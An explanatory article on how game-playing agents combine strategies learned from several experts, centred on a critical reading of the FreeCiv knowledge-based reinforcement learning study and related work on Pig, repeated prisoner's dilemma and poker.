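# Do game-playing agents combine parts of different human strategies, and how can their strategy switches be observed?

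## What it means for an agent to combine strategies

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game, usually by a rule it has learned rather than one a programmer wrote. Many agents learn from the play or advice of experts, who may be players or other programs and need not play perfectly. A strategy is a recognisable pattern of choices sustained over many moves, such as keeping few cities in a game of empire-building. Most complex games allow more than one good strategy, so experts often disagree. *Playing a Strategy Game with Knowledge-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voss, Nechepurenko and colleagues, 2019) reported that its agent for the game FreeCiv followed one expert's strategy early on and another's later.

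### States, actions and policies

The dice game Pig is simple enough to show all the concepts at once, and the computer scientist Todd Neller uses it to teach them in the course project *Solving the Dice Game Pig*. Two players race to 100 points. On each turn, a player rolls a die as often as they like and adds up the results, but rolling a 1 ends the turn and loses all the points from that turn. The player can instead "hold", which adds the turn total to their score and passes the die.

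The state is the part of the agent's current situation that its policy can take into account. In Pig, it consists of the player's score, the opponent's score and the turn total. The actions are roll and hold. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and π(a | s) is the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s. "Hold at 20" is a policy. With a turn total of k, one more roll adds an average of 20/6 points (the faces 2 to 6 sum to 20, and each comes up one time in six) and loses an average of k/6. The gain and the loss are equal at k = 20, which is why the policy uses that number. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one game.

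Reward is the quantity the agent should maximize. The aim in Pig is to win rather than to collect points, so let the reward be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The value function gives the expected reward from following a given policy from a given state onward. With this choice of reward, it is the probability that the policy wins from that state.

*Playing Pig Optimally* (2020) gives a case where playing for points and playing to win require different actions. A player has 78 points and a turn total of 20, and the opponent has 99 points. Under the "hold at 20" strategy, the player holds and reaches 98, and the opponent then wins with any roll but a 1. If the opponent does roll a 1, the player still has to roll something other than a 1 to win. Counting later turns, holding gives the player a 1 in 7 chance of winning. Rolling again is much better, because it wins at once on anything but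 a 1, which gives the player a chance of at least 5 in 6.

Neller computed the best action for every state. Write V(i, j, k) for the value of having i points against the opponent's j with a turn total of k. The two actions are then worth:

- hold: 1 − V(j, i + k, 0)
- roll: ⅙ [1 − V(j, i, 0)] + ⅙ [V(i, j, k + 2) + … + V(i, j, k + 6)]

The method, value iteration, starts from guessed values, replaces each with the larger of these two numbers, and repeats until the values settle. A player who moves first and follows the resulting policy beats a "hold at 20" player in 58.7 percent of games. Nobody could memorise the policy, so Neller and Presser (2010), in *Practical Play of the Dice Game Pig*, looked for a simple rule that plays nearly as well. One good rule uses three integers: if either player has 71 points or more, the player rolls until the turn wins the game or a 1 ends it; otherwise the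 player holds at 21 plus an eighth of the opponent's lead (or minus an eighth of their own).

### Imitation and trial and error

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded play. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses pairs of an observation and the action a demonstrator took, as Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) explain in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*. Training adjusts the policy to give those actions high probability, without using reward. An agent that cloned "hold at 20" players would therefore hold in the 99-to-78 case too, and lose as they do. If the records come from several people, the same state appears with different actions, and a policy trained by plain cloning learns little more than how often each action occurred.

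Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, raising the probability of actions that led to more reward. The aim is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. This can work without human demonstrations. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned entirely from games against itself. But an agent starting from nothing may need a very large number of games to find a plan that pays off only at the end, so researchers often begin with human play and improve on it with reward. The human experts then supply the strategies, and reward-based training can favour one expert's way of playing in some states and another's elsewhere.

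### Five things an agent might do with several experts

An agent might learn Pig from two players, a cautious one who holds at 20 and a bold one who holds at 30. The players' records are easy to tell apart because the cautious player banks 20 to 25 points in a turn and the bold player banks 30 to 35, unless a smaller total wins the game.

An agent might copy one expert throughout. If it copies the cautious player, every turn it banks in every game falls in the cautious range, and the record contains no sign of the bold player's strategy.

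The agent might instead pick one expert at the start of each game and keep to that choice. Each game then looks like the work of one person, and only a comparison across games reveals two. *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (2019) trains a network with a categorical latent variable, which takes one of a fixed number of values. These values come to represent the different behaviours in the demonstrations, so an agent can follow one behaviour for a whole game by keeping the variable at the same value.

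Splicing means following one expert's strategy for a stretch of the game and another's for the next. In the record of a single game, banked turns go from the low twenties to the thirties partway through, and the strategy switch is the point where the best description of the play changes. The agent has a composite policy, which is one policy whose choices come from, or match, different experts in different situations. *APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026) describes an agent explicitly designed to do this. It contains several "actors", each starting from its own set of demonstrations, plus one trained without any. In every state s, a selector chooses actor l with a probability proportional to exp(V_l(s)/η), where V_l(s) is the estimated value of letting that actor play and η sets how strongly the selector favours the highest estimate. On maze tasks with unsuitable demonstrations,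 imitation learning failed, while this agent succeeded sooner than one that learned from scratch.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect in language models, called skill selection. A model trained on the writing of many specialists answers legal questions as the lawyers would and cryptography questions as the cryptographers would. It can outperform every one of its sources if people write mostly about what they know. The analogy with games is loose because a question's topic is clear from the start, while a game moves gradually from one phase to another.

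Blending combines the experts' choices on every move, by voting or averaging. With a turn total of 24, the cautious player holds and the bold player rolls, so an equal mixture of the two chooses either action with equal probability. The record then contains banked turns ranging from 20 to 35 within the same game, including totals of 26 to 29, which neither expert would bank unless they won the game. Averaging the two thresholds instead gives a consistent "hold at 25" policy, which is stronger than "hold at 20". The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes two general formulas, a mixture, which takes a weighted sum of the experts' action probabilities, and a product, which multiplies them so that an action ranks high only if no expert rules it out.

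Whether blending helps depends on how the experts differ. If they agree on the right answer and err in different directions, voting cancels the errors. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only a fifth of the facts in an invented world, and it answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found that a chess model could sometimes outplay every player in its training data when it kept close to its most probable moves. If the experts have different but equally good plans, averaging them can produce a plan that fails. Pearce and colleagues simulated an arcade claw machine in which each demonstration grabs one of several toys. A policy that minimises the average squared error can learn to aim between two toys, where no demonstrator aimed and there may be nothing to grab. *Information Maximizing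 Curriculum* (2023) avoids such averaging by training several component policies that each specialise in part of the data.

Lastly, the agent may find a strategy that none of the experts plays. Long stretches of its recorded play then match none of them. The new strategy can still be built from what the experts know. Abreu and colleagues had models answer questions that required two facts, each known to a different expert, when no expert knew both. They call success at this "skill generalisation". The strategy can also be learned without the experts, as when the selector of Rietz and colleagues gives control of the game to the actor that never saw a demonstration.

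### Resemblance, descent and internal switches

Suppose an agent plays like expert A for the first hundred moves and like expert B after that. Saying that the agent "switched from A's strategy to B's" could mean three things, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before.

The weakest sense is resemblance, where the agent's play looks like A's and later like B's. Comparing records can settle whether this happens, provided that "neither" is a possible result. If A and B are the only candidates, one will be the better match for every stretch of play, however poor the match.

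Descent means that the agent learned those stretches from A and B during training. Likeness is weak evidence for it, because the game itself leads good players towards the same moves. AlphaZero never trained on human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its neural network. They trained probes, simple statistical models that predict a concept such as king safety from the activity in the network's layers, and many of these predictions were more accurate than predictions from the raw board position. If AlphaZero had learned from grandmasters, the same finding would have looked like proof that they taught it these concepts. To establish descent, one has to show that training on A's games changed how the agent plays, for instance by training a second agent without them and finding that the A-like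 stretch is gone.

The most demanding claim is that an agent switches strategies internally, meaning that it holds a representation of "strategy A" and its play changes because a representation of "strategy B" replaces it. An agent could have learned its opening from A and its endgame from B and still contain only many separate responses to separate states. Around the end of 2022, *200 COP in MI*, a post on reverse-engineering neural networks, listed among its open problems how far reinforcement learning agents are such bundles of habits and whether they represent goals at all. A successful probe for "strategy A" would not prove an internal switch either. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation, so the information might be in the network without affecting any move.

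### Why a fixed policy can appear to switch

A record of play can make one strategy look like a combination of two, as the three-integer rule for Pig shows. With a turn total of 24, a player using the rule holds when the score is 10 to 10, as the cautious player would, but rolls when behind 66 to 72, as the bold player would. An observer who knew only the cautious and bold players would report a splice, with the switch when someone reached 71. But the player followed the same rule all game, and that rule came from mathematical analysis, not from either expert.

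The same can happen in any game. A policy maps states to actions, and states change mostly in one direction as the game proceeds: scores rise, pieces leave the board, and empty land runs out. A fixed policy will therefore reliably produce early behaviour and then late behaviour, even if no part of the agent keeps track of a strategy.

One way to look for something more is to hold the situation constant and vary what the agent remembers. In *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, Galozy (2026) writes the policy as π(a | o, h), where o is what the agent observes now and h is what it has accumulated internally. The test brings the agent to the same observation through two different histories and sums the absolute differences between the action probabilities. The sum ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for behaviour with no overlap. A player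 using the three-integer rule scores 0 because, for example, that player always rolls at 66 against 72 with a turn total of 24, regardless of how the game got there.

Galozy tried the measure in a small grid world where a detour reveals which of two places holds the reward. A policy that used the clue scored 2, a majority-vote policy scored 1, and a policy that ignored the clue and always went to the likelier place scored 0. The policy that ignored the clue still got a high return when the reward was in the likelier place nine times out of ten, and its weakness showed only when the odds were reversed. Galozy also proves that averaging two policies that both depend on memory can cancel that dependence completely, so a blend of experts who each switch based on what they remember might not switch at all.

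However, the score does not correspond neatly to internal switches. The clue-using policy stores a fact about the world in memory, which is very different from representing a strategy. A score of 0 is also compatible with a real internal switch. The selector that Rietz and colleagues built uses only the current state, so the history makes no difference to its choice, yet it does pass control from one actor to another. Because the actors keep learning from reward, the one that started from B's demonstrations may no longer play much like B, even when it is in control. In an agent without labelled parts, researchers first have to find the suspected representation, then alter it and see whether the play changes.

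The FreeCiv agent learned which of the experts' rules to prefer in each of 185 clusters of similar game states. It has no component that selects a whole strategy, so the change of strategy that Voss and colleagues describe could be the result of a fixed policy applied to new states.

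## The FreeCiv experiment with eleven players' strategies

FreeCiv is a free, open-source game based on the Civilization series. Players found cities, research technologies, trade and fight on a map of square tiles, and one way to win is to reach the star Alpha Centauri first. Voss and colleagues chose it partly because opposite plans can succeed. A player can keep a few cities on a small territory or settle a whole continent, and can focus on research or war.

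The researchers worked at Arago, a Frankfurt company whose product had to handle conflicting advice from human experts. The product, HIRO, automates companies' IT operations by combining human expertise with machine learning. If a hard drive is full, one technician may check the temporary files first and another the log files. A conventional rule-based system needs a single answer, so its designers have to choose between them. Voss and colleagues wanted to keep both rules and let the system learn by trial and error when to use each. FreeCiv was also a public demonstration of HIRO. In a press release, Arago presented the game as the next step for AI after chess, *Jeopardy!*, Atari games and Go.

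### Turning players into rules

Arago looked for its experts among the game's fans. In *Want to Help Create a Better AI?*, the forum user mir3x passed on the company's invitation. It asked people to play at least two games and explain how they won, in return for non-cash rewards. Arago promised to combine the best players' knowledge in a single computer opponent.

Voss and colleagues asked 18 players to play two games each on the same map, one for each of two nations, while thinking aloud. An engineer watched over a shared video stream, asked about particular decisions and took notes. The researchers then kept the 11 players who played strongly and comfortably beat the game's built-in computer opponents.

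The engineers wrote each player's strategy as rules, each with a command that the system runs when the rule's conditions hold. For example, when settlers stand on the tile listed in the system's working memory as their destination, one simple rule has them found a city there. About 440 common rules covered basics such as founding and defending cities, exploring and building a spaceship. The players' own rules covered the larger choices, including whether to aim for space or conquest, which government to adopt and whether to favour research or production.

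Including the common rules, the sets ranged from 486 rules for the player Sentry to 755 for Suomi. Subtracting the common rules leaves about 46 specific to Sentry and about 315 specific to Suomi. Every set therefore shared more than half of its rules with all the others.

The eleven "experts" in the experiment are programs, each based on an engineer's understanding of two games played by one person. All of those games took place on one map, but the programs later played in five set-ups. An agent that beats the Suomi rule set would not necessarily beat the person called Suomi, who might have adapted to an unfamiliar map in ways that never came up in the two recorded games.

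The rule sets first played a tournament in which each pair met ten times, twice in each of the five set-ups, for a total of 550 games. The built-in computer players also took part in most of these games and won only one. The published results add up to 63 wins in 100 games for Mirex, the strongest set, followed by Tatamo with 59 and Suomi with 58. Sentry came last with 30. Tatamo kept fewer than 10 cities and Suomi built 30 to 40, but they won five games each against one another. This fits the researchers' view that the game rewards both approaches to expansion about equally.

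### Learning which rule to use

Voss and colleagues then merged all the rules into one collection. Several rules could now apply at once and give different commands, so the agent had to learn which to follow.

It could not learn this separately for every possible situation, because the map has 4,000 tiles and each can be in dozens of conditions. So the researchers described each turn by 33 features, such as the score, population, tax rates, nation and number of technologies learned. They gave more weight to features that correlated strongly with winning in the tournament, so the score, population and number of technologies counted most.

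The researchers grouped the resulting 386,895 records with k-means, a method that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each record to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats. After trying various numbers, they chose 185 clusters. On every turn of a new game, the agent finds the nearest cluster centre and treats that cluster as the state.

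The agent received a reward of −1 for each turn, without discounting, so the best result was a quick win. Losing carried a heavier penalty, especially if an enemy destroyed the agent's nation, because the researchers wanted to encourage peaceful play. If a game ends on turn N, and games are typically in a given cluster around turn t, the return from that cluster is:

- for a win: −(N − t)
- for losing the race to Alpha Centauri: −(2N − t)
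- for being destroyed: −(1000 − N + t)

For a game that ends on turn 300 and a cluster typical of turn 100, these come to −200, −500 and −800. (For the return of a whole game that ends in destruction, the published formula is 1000 − N, without the minus sign. This must be a slip, since the researchers explain that earlier destruction should give a lower return.)

The agent learned by Monte Carlo reinforcement learning, which updates its estimates from the result of each completed game. It kept an average return for each rule in each cluster. A rule used in a won game got credit for the win even if it had contributed nothing, so the agent needed many games to separate useful rules from those that happened to be used alongside them. The merged collection may have held as many as 2,400 rules, if no two players shared any. With 185 clusters and only 600 training games, many of the averages must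 have been based on very little experience.

When several rules applied, the agent chose between them at random, with probabilities that favoured the better ones. The calculation went as follows:

1. Rescale the average returns in the cluster to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled average is the rule's mean, μ.
2. Compute a standard deviation, σ, from how far the returns in games where the rule was used lie from the cluster's expected return.
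3. Draw a bell curve for each applicable rule with its μ and σ.
4. Take the rule with the highest mean and subtract its standard deviation from that mean, which gives a cut-off L.
5. Make each rule's probability proportional to the area of its curve above L.

Suppose two rules apply, with means of 0.8 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.2. The cut-off is 0.6. About 84 percent of the first curve lies above it and about 31 percent of the second, so the agent picks the first rule 73 percent of the time. If both standard deviations fall to 0.1, the cut-off rises to 0.7 and the first rule's probability rises to 97 percent. Voss and colleagues do not explain how they put σ, which their formula measures in turns, on the same scale as μ. The agent also occasionally chose completely at random, so that it would keep trying rules that had done badly.

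A full game took 8 to 12 hours, so the 600 training games amount to 200 to 300 days of continuous play. In each training game, the agent faced two built-in computer players and one other rule-based agent, which used either the merged collection or one of the eleven expert sets.

### The trained agent's results

After training, the agent played ten games against each expert rule set and won all 110. It took 287 turns on average to win, compared with 291 for Tatamo, the fastest of the expert sets. It also scored higher and produced more resources.

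Voss and colleagues attribute the wins to this speed advantage, but four turns seems very little to explain a record of 110 to 0. One likely reason the difference looks so small is that the averages appear to include only the games each player won. The trained agent won every game, so its average includes its slow games. Tatamo's average would leave out the 41 of its 100 tournament games that it lost, which were probably slower than its wins. The typical difference in speed may therefore be much larger than four turns.

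The wins are strong evidence that the agent was not simply copying one of the experts. A copy of Mirex would win about half its games against Mirex, and its chance of winning ten out of ten would be about 1 in 1,000. Choosing the best expert for each opponent would not explain the wins either, because none of the other ten sets won more than five of its ten games against Tatamo, while the trained agent won all ten.

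However, the agent might have picked a different expert for each map and starting position and never changed strategy partway through a game. The published table gives only the total for each pair of players, so Tatamo may have lost to one expert on the island maps and to another on the continents. The agent had the information to make such a choice, because the nation was one of the 33 features and each nation had a fixed starting position.

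The choice of opponents also makes the result less general. In some training games, the agent played against the same fixed rule sets it later faced in the test, so it could have discovered weaknesses peculiar to them. A test against a twelfth player's rules, held back during training, would have shown how much of the advantage carried over to new opponents. The researchers reported no such test, and no games between the trained agent and the eleven people.

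### Did it switch from Tatamo's strategy to Suomi's?

The claim that the agent switched strategies is based on its number of cities. Tatamo's rules kept the number "strictly under 10" so that the citizens stayed easy to control. Suomi's allowed no new cities to be founded after the first 30 to 40, and the other nine sets had no limit. According to Voss and colleagues, the trained agent followed Tatamo's strategy in the first phase of the game and had 11 cities, then switched to Suomi's and went above 30, and finally expanded without restriction. They illustrate this with a graph of city numbers in single games. A second graph shows the agent's population growing larger than any expert's.

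The first part of this description is not quite accurate, because an agent that obeyed Tatamo's limit would never have reached 11 cities. The agent might have followed Tatamo's rule most of the time and another player's once or twice, which is plausible when an agent chooses rules at random. In that case, the early phase was already a mixture, and "Tatamo's strategy" describes it only approximately.

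The second part is even harder to establish from the number of cities, because an agent with no limit also passes through 30 and 40 cities as it grows. A pause would distinguish Suomi's rule, with the count staying level somewhere between 30 and 40 before rising again. A count "above 30" followed by unrestricted growth is equally consistent with an agent that dropped its limit once and never used Suomi's rule.

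The map can also cause a pause in expansion. In Small Islands, each player's home island has room for at most two cities, so the player can't expand further until they can cross the sea. In Medium Islands, the home island holds a comfortable number of cities, and the player must then choose between developing those and settling overseas. An agent with no rule limiting its cities could fill its island, stop for a while, and start again after acquiring ships. Its graph would look like a cautious strategy followed by an expansive one. The researchers do not say which map their example comes from.

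They also do not say how often the pattern occurred. Their test alone produced 110 games with the trained agent, and those games varied because of chance events and random choices. The claim would be much stronger if most of them showed a long pause near ten cities on maps with plenty of free land. If only a few did, the example might be just one of the many shapes such graphs can take.

Even a clear pattern would concern only one part of a strategy. The agent chose between individual rules, so it could have combined Tatamo's city limit with Suomi's tax policy and Mirex's approach to war. If the agent switched fully from one player's strategy to another's, several kinds of decision would change at about the same time and in the same direction. The study reports such detail only for the number of cities.

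A fixed policy could also produce any change that did occur, as with the three-integer rule in Pig. Score, population and technology matter most in defining the clusters, and all three tend to grow during a game, so the agent moves from "early" clusters to "late" ones. If Tatamo's limit has a high value in the early clusters and a low value in the late ones, the agent will start with few cities and expand later.

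The system has a working memory, and a rule's conditions can refer to it. For example, the rule for founding a city looks up the destination there. An earlier decision can therefore affect which rules are available later. But the agent's learned preference among the available rules depends only on the current cluster. It draws a new rule each time a conflict arises, without considering which player's rule it followed last time.

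### What was built in and what was learned

Voss and colleagues conclude that the agent "picked up the fragments from different expert knowledge bases" to make its own strategy. Some mixing was bound to happen because the agent could choose only from the common rules and the experts' rules, so an untrained agent choosing at random would also have combined fragments from all eleven players.

Descent from human play is usually hard to prove, but in this experiment it is certain for every strategic rule the agent used, because the engineers wrote the rules down from particular players' games. The agent could combine these rules into new patterns of play, but it could not invent a new rule.

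The agent did learn which rules to prefer in each cluster, and its wins suggest that it learned this well. Every rule in the merged collection came from one of the separate sets, so the improvement must have come from how the rules were combined, which training determined. Comparing the agent with one that chose at random from the merged rules would have shown how much the training contributed. A comparison with an agent that used the best single expert for each map and nation would have shown whether combining players within a game was better than choosing one beforehand. There are good theoretical reasons to expect that it can be, but this experiment did not test it.

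### Choosing where to build cities

Nechepurenko, Voss and Gritsenko (2019) applied the same method to a narrower problem in a companion study, *Comparing Knowledge-based Reinforcement Learning to Neural Networks in a Strategy Game*: how an agent should choose sites for its cities. They played only the first 120 turns of each game, when most of the settling happens, and measured the total output of all the agent's cities. They calculated this by adding up the food, trade, gold, luxury and science points produced on every turn, plus twice the production points.

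In the rule-based version, each possible site received a score made up of points for 14 features. Nine were types of terrain, and the other five concerned special resources and water, including one for whales, which many players prized. The players valued these features differently; one might prefer grassland to plains, while another cared most about special resources. The engineers therefore wrote several rules for each feature, each awarding a different number of points, and the agent learned which one to use.

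A single decision could thus combine several players' opinions, for example by adding one player's value for grassland to another's for whales, which is closer to blending strategies than to splicing them.

For the other version, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict how much a city would produce in its first 100 turns. The network had one hidden layer of 95 units and learned from just over 2,700 different examples from 1,100 earlier games. Both versions used the same rules and reinforcement learning for everything else.

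| | Rules from players | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average output over about 1,000 games | 22,400 | 20,500 |
| Average output in the last 100 games | 24,000 | 21,400 |
| Improvement from the starting level | 49% | 36% |
| Most common terrain for a city | plains (over 40%) | grassland (over 60%) |

Nechepurenko and colleagues put the rule-based version's average advantage at 13 percent, but in the table it is 9 percent for the whole run and 12 percent for the last hundred games. The rule-based agent favoured the coast, and its cities covered almost twice as much ocean as the network's. The network placed more than a tenth of its cities in the desert, which is poor land for a city. The researchers suspect that it had seen too few examples of desert to judge it well.

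The comparison favoured the rules because only the rule-based version continued to learn how to judge sites after the network's initial training. The researchers considered retraining the network on the new games but found that 1,000 games would add only seven new examples. Every game started in the same place, so the first cities were nearly always on the same land, and few later cities existed for the 100 turns needed to measure their output. The network had also learned to predict one city's output over 100 turns, whereas the experiment measured the output of all cities by turn 120. A city founded on turn 90 has only 30 turns to contribute, so the best site over 100 turns may not be the best site for that city.

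The study therefore supports the conclusion that, when data are scarce, adjusting a few human judgements by trial and error can work better than a fixed prediction from a small network. It is weaker evidence about combining experts. Showing that a mixture of the players' scores beats each player's own would require running the same agent with one player's scores at a time. The researchers compared the output of both versions with that of the three best human players and the expert rule sets, but those players and programs also differed from the agent in everything else they did. Nechepurenko, Voss and Gritsenko (2020) later presented the work at the HAIS conference.

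### Tracing a move back to a player

An agent built from written rules offers a much better way to study strategy switches than a graph of city numbers. Nechepurenko and colleagues describe the system's decisions as transparent, unlike a neural network's. When rules conflict, the system finds the applicable ones, calculates a probability for each and runs one. A rule trace would record these steps, along with the turn, the cluster and the player who supplied each rule.

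With such a trace, one could test the claim about Tatamo and Suomi by calculating what share of the agent's decisions about founding cities followed each player's rules on turns 1 to 50, 51 to 100, and so on. If the agent switched, Tatamo's share would fall and Suomi's would rise. The same calculation for taxes, research and war would show whether these changed at the same time or whether the agent had adopted only a city limit.

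Suomi contributed about 315 rules and Sentry about 46, so a count of whose rules ran would favor Suomi even if the agent had no preference. A fair measure compares how often the agent chose a player's rule with how often that rule was available. Some rules may also have come from more than one player, and the trace would have to list each of those players. A rule can run often without affecting the result, so a trace that identifies the source of a decision doesn't show how important the decision was.

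Voss and colleagues did not publish an analysis of this kind. They repeated the claim about city numbers in the journal version (*SN Computer Science*, March 2020), with the same figures and no count of how often the pattern occurred.

Researchers could still answer part of the question by examining the games. Voss and Nechepurenko (2019) released 600 complete games (12.4 gigabytes) under an open licence in *FreeCiv games played by Knowledge-based Reinforcement Learning*. If the collection includes games by the trained agent, anyone could plot the number of cities in each one, sort the graphs by map, and see how often the count levels off near ten and again between 30 and 40. The collection's one-sentence description does not specify whether these are training games, tournament games or both, and it does not mention rule traces.

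Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment. Arago told the FreeCiv community that it would provide its computer opponent once the program could beat the best players. A forum member later asked whether the company had done so, and nobody in the discussion reported a release. Researchers still work with the game, and *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) proposes reward signals for FreeCiv agents based on replays of earlier games.

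## Other agents assembled from known strategies: repeated games, poker and Civilization

Several research groups have built agents out of strategies they already had. Because they know what each part is and where it came from, their experiments can test whether a combination plays better than the best strategy in it, a question the FreeCiv study left open.

### Combining recorded games

Au, Kraus and Nau (2008), in *Synthesis of Strategies from Interaction Traces*, built new strategies from records of other agents' games, without seeing those agents' programs. One of their test games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time in each round to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

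In a three-round example, the opponent is "tit for tat" with probability 0.7 and "tit for two tats" with probability 0.3. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, while tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row. Six records are available:

| Opponent | Recorded player's moves | Opponent's moves | Player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C C D | C C C | 11 |
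| Tit for tat | D C C | C D C | 8 |
| Tit for tat | D D D | C D D | 7 |
| Tit for two tats | C C C | C C C | 9 |
| Tit for two tats | D C D | C C C | 13 |
| Tit for two tats | D D D | C C D | 11 |

The best records are C C D against tit for tat and D C D against tit for two tats. No agent can use both, because it must make its first move before it knows which opponent it faces. Two records with different moves are compatible only if the opponents behave differently before the records diverge, so that the agent can tell which one to follow. Two of the nine possible pairs are compatible. Playing D D D against both opponents earns an average of 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 11 = 8.2 points. Playing D C C against tit for tat and D C D against tit for two tats earns 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 13 = 9.5, so the best composite defects, cooperates, and then defects again only if the opponent did not retaliate.

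For larger collections, the algorithm works through the records as a tree. At each of the opponent's possible replies, it adds up the points, weighted by probability. At each of the agent's own moves, it keeps the option with the highest total and drops any option that would require incompatible records. It could process 500,000 records in under 15 minutes.

The result is the best combination of the available records, which may not be the best strategy. In the example, playing C C D earns 11 points against either opponent, more than the composite's 9.5. The algorithm doesn't find this strategy because no record includes C C D played against tit for two tats.

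During a game, the agent discards each record that stops matching the opponent's moves and follows those that remain. If at least one record still matches at the end, the agent has made the same moves as one expert in one recorded game, so an observer would have to compare several games to discover that it copies more than one expert. It changes source within a game only if it runs out of matching records and needs a fallback strategy.

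Au and colleagues tested the method with 126 agents, 117 of them written by students, in the prisoner's dilemma and two similar games, Chicken and Battle of the Sexes. They gave each agent a composite strategy and kept its original strategy as the fallback. The records came from four fifths of the agents, and the test opponents from the remaining fifth. Average scores rose by 5 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, 11 percent in Chicken and 26 percent in Battle of the Sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents needed the fallback in only 15 percent of games, probably because many students had written variations on well-known strategies.

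The method requires estimating how often each opponent will appear. Au and colleagues also note that the method would not be enough for chess, where expert games usually reach positions that no player has seen before.

### Voting compared with selecting an expert

Rubin and Watson (2011), in *On Combining Decisions from Multiple Expert Imitators for Performance*, directly compared blending with switching. They built imitators of strong poker programs from the 2010 computer poker competition. Each imitator looks up what its expert did in the most similar recorded situation. One version always takes the expert's most frequent action, and the other picks an action at random, in proportion to how often the expert chose it. With three experts, this gave six imitators for limit poker, where bet sizes are fixed, and six more for no-limit poker.

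For every decision, the voting agent took the action that most of the three "most frequent action" imitators chose. If all three chose differently, it used the choice of one imitator that the researchers had designated.

The selecting agent chose one of the six imitators before each hand and followed it until the hand ended. It picked the imitator j with the highest value of x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ), where x̄ⱼ is the imitator's average profit against the current opponent, nⱼ is the number of hands it has played and n is the total number of hands. The second term is large for imitators that have played little, so the agent keeps trying them. To reduce the effect of lucky cards, Rubin and Watson measured profit relative to what a simple baseline strategy would be expected to earn with the same cards. They could do this only for hands in which nobody folded.

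Each agent played 30,000 hands against each of two opponents. The table gives average winnings per hand, in small bets for limit poker and big blinds for no-limit.

| | Fell Omen 2 (limit) | AlistairBot (limit) | MCTSBot (no-limit) | SimpleBot (no-limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | 0.013 | 0.688 | 1.333 | 0.593 |
| Voting | 0.008 | 0.673 | 1.314 | 0.545 |
| Best single imitator | 0.008 | 0.695 | 1.778 | 0.794 |

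The selecting agent did better than the voting agent against all four opponents, but the margins of error overlap every time. The comparison was also uneven because the selecting agent had six imitators to draw on and the voting agent had three.

Against an opponent that never adapts, an agent that picks one imitator per hand earns a weighted average of what the imitators earn, so its expected winnings cannot exceed those of the best imitator. Fell Omen 2 plays a strategy based on game-theoretic equilibrium, so the selecting agent's lead over the best imitator against it was probably luck. Selection helps when different imitators are best against different opponents, as in limit poker, where the Sartre imitator did best against Fell Omen 2 and the Rockhopper imitator did best against AlistairBot. In no-limit poker, the Hyperborean imitator was best against both opponents, so there was nothing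 to gain by using any other.

The selecting agent was not good at finding the right imitator. Against AlistairBot, it mostly used the one that earned the least of the six when used alone. Rubin and Watson blame noisy data and possibly exaggerated profit estimates. AlistairBot adapts to its opponent, so frequent changes of style may have disrupted this, but the experiment didn't test that.

In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, selection has a clearer advantage. Sugiyama, Obata and colleagues (2010), in *Optimistic Selection Rule Better Than Majority Voting System*, ran many copies of one program, each with different random numbers. They got better results by playing the move of whichever copy gave its position the highest evaluation than by taking a majority vote. With 16 or more copies, the strongest programs' winning rate rose from 50 percent to 60 percent or higher. But since the copies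 all had the same strategy, this is evidence about combining calculations rather than combining experts.

A compromise between the two methods can beat both. Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2021), in *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added new behaviour to trained game characters without retraining them. They compared four ways to combine a main policy π₀ with a second policy π₁:

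- average the two policies' action probabilities
- multiply the probabilities
- switch to π₁ completely whenever its entropy is low enough compared with that of π₀
- use the weighted mixture H·π₀ + (1 − H)·π₁, where H is the entropy of π₁

Entropy (H) measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. If π₁ strongly prefers one action and H is 0.1, the mixture gives π₁ 90 percent of the weight. If π₁ has little preference, the main policy gets most of the weight.

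In a room with red boxes and green balls, Sestini and colleagues combined a policy that collected boxes with one that collected balls. The weighted mixture did best and equalled a policy trained from scratch to collect both. It also did best in a dungeon game, where multiplying the policies came second and switching completely between them did worse than either. Plain averaging failed entirely when the main policy had learned to pick up loot and the second had learned to avoid it. The weighted mixture relies on each policy strongly favouring an action only where it is competent. That was a reasonable assumption here because each second policy had a narrow task.

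### When stitched poker strategies fit badly

Rubin and Watson's agents never changed expert in the middle of a hand, but Gibson and Szafron's agents, described in *On Strategy Stitching in Large Extensive Form Multiplayer Games* (2011), do so by design. Two-player limit Texas Hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ situations that a player can tell apart, far too many for Gibson and Szafron's computers. Researchers therefore sort similar hands into groups and compute one response for each group. Gibson and Szafron computed a "base" strategy for the whole game with coarse groups, then "expert" strategies with much finer groups for particular parts of the game, such as everything after an early raise. The agent switches from the base strategy to an expert when play enters that expert's part of the game.

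The base strategy and the expert can work badly together for two reasons. The base strategy is designed around its own weaker play after the handover, so it may avoid situations that the expert would handle well. The expert also depends on an assumption about how the players reached its part of the game. If it wrongly assumes that the opponent followed the base strategy, its estimate of the opponent's likely cards will be wrong.

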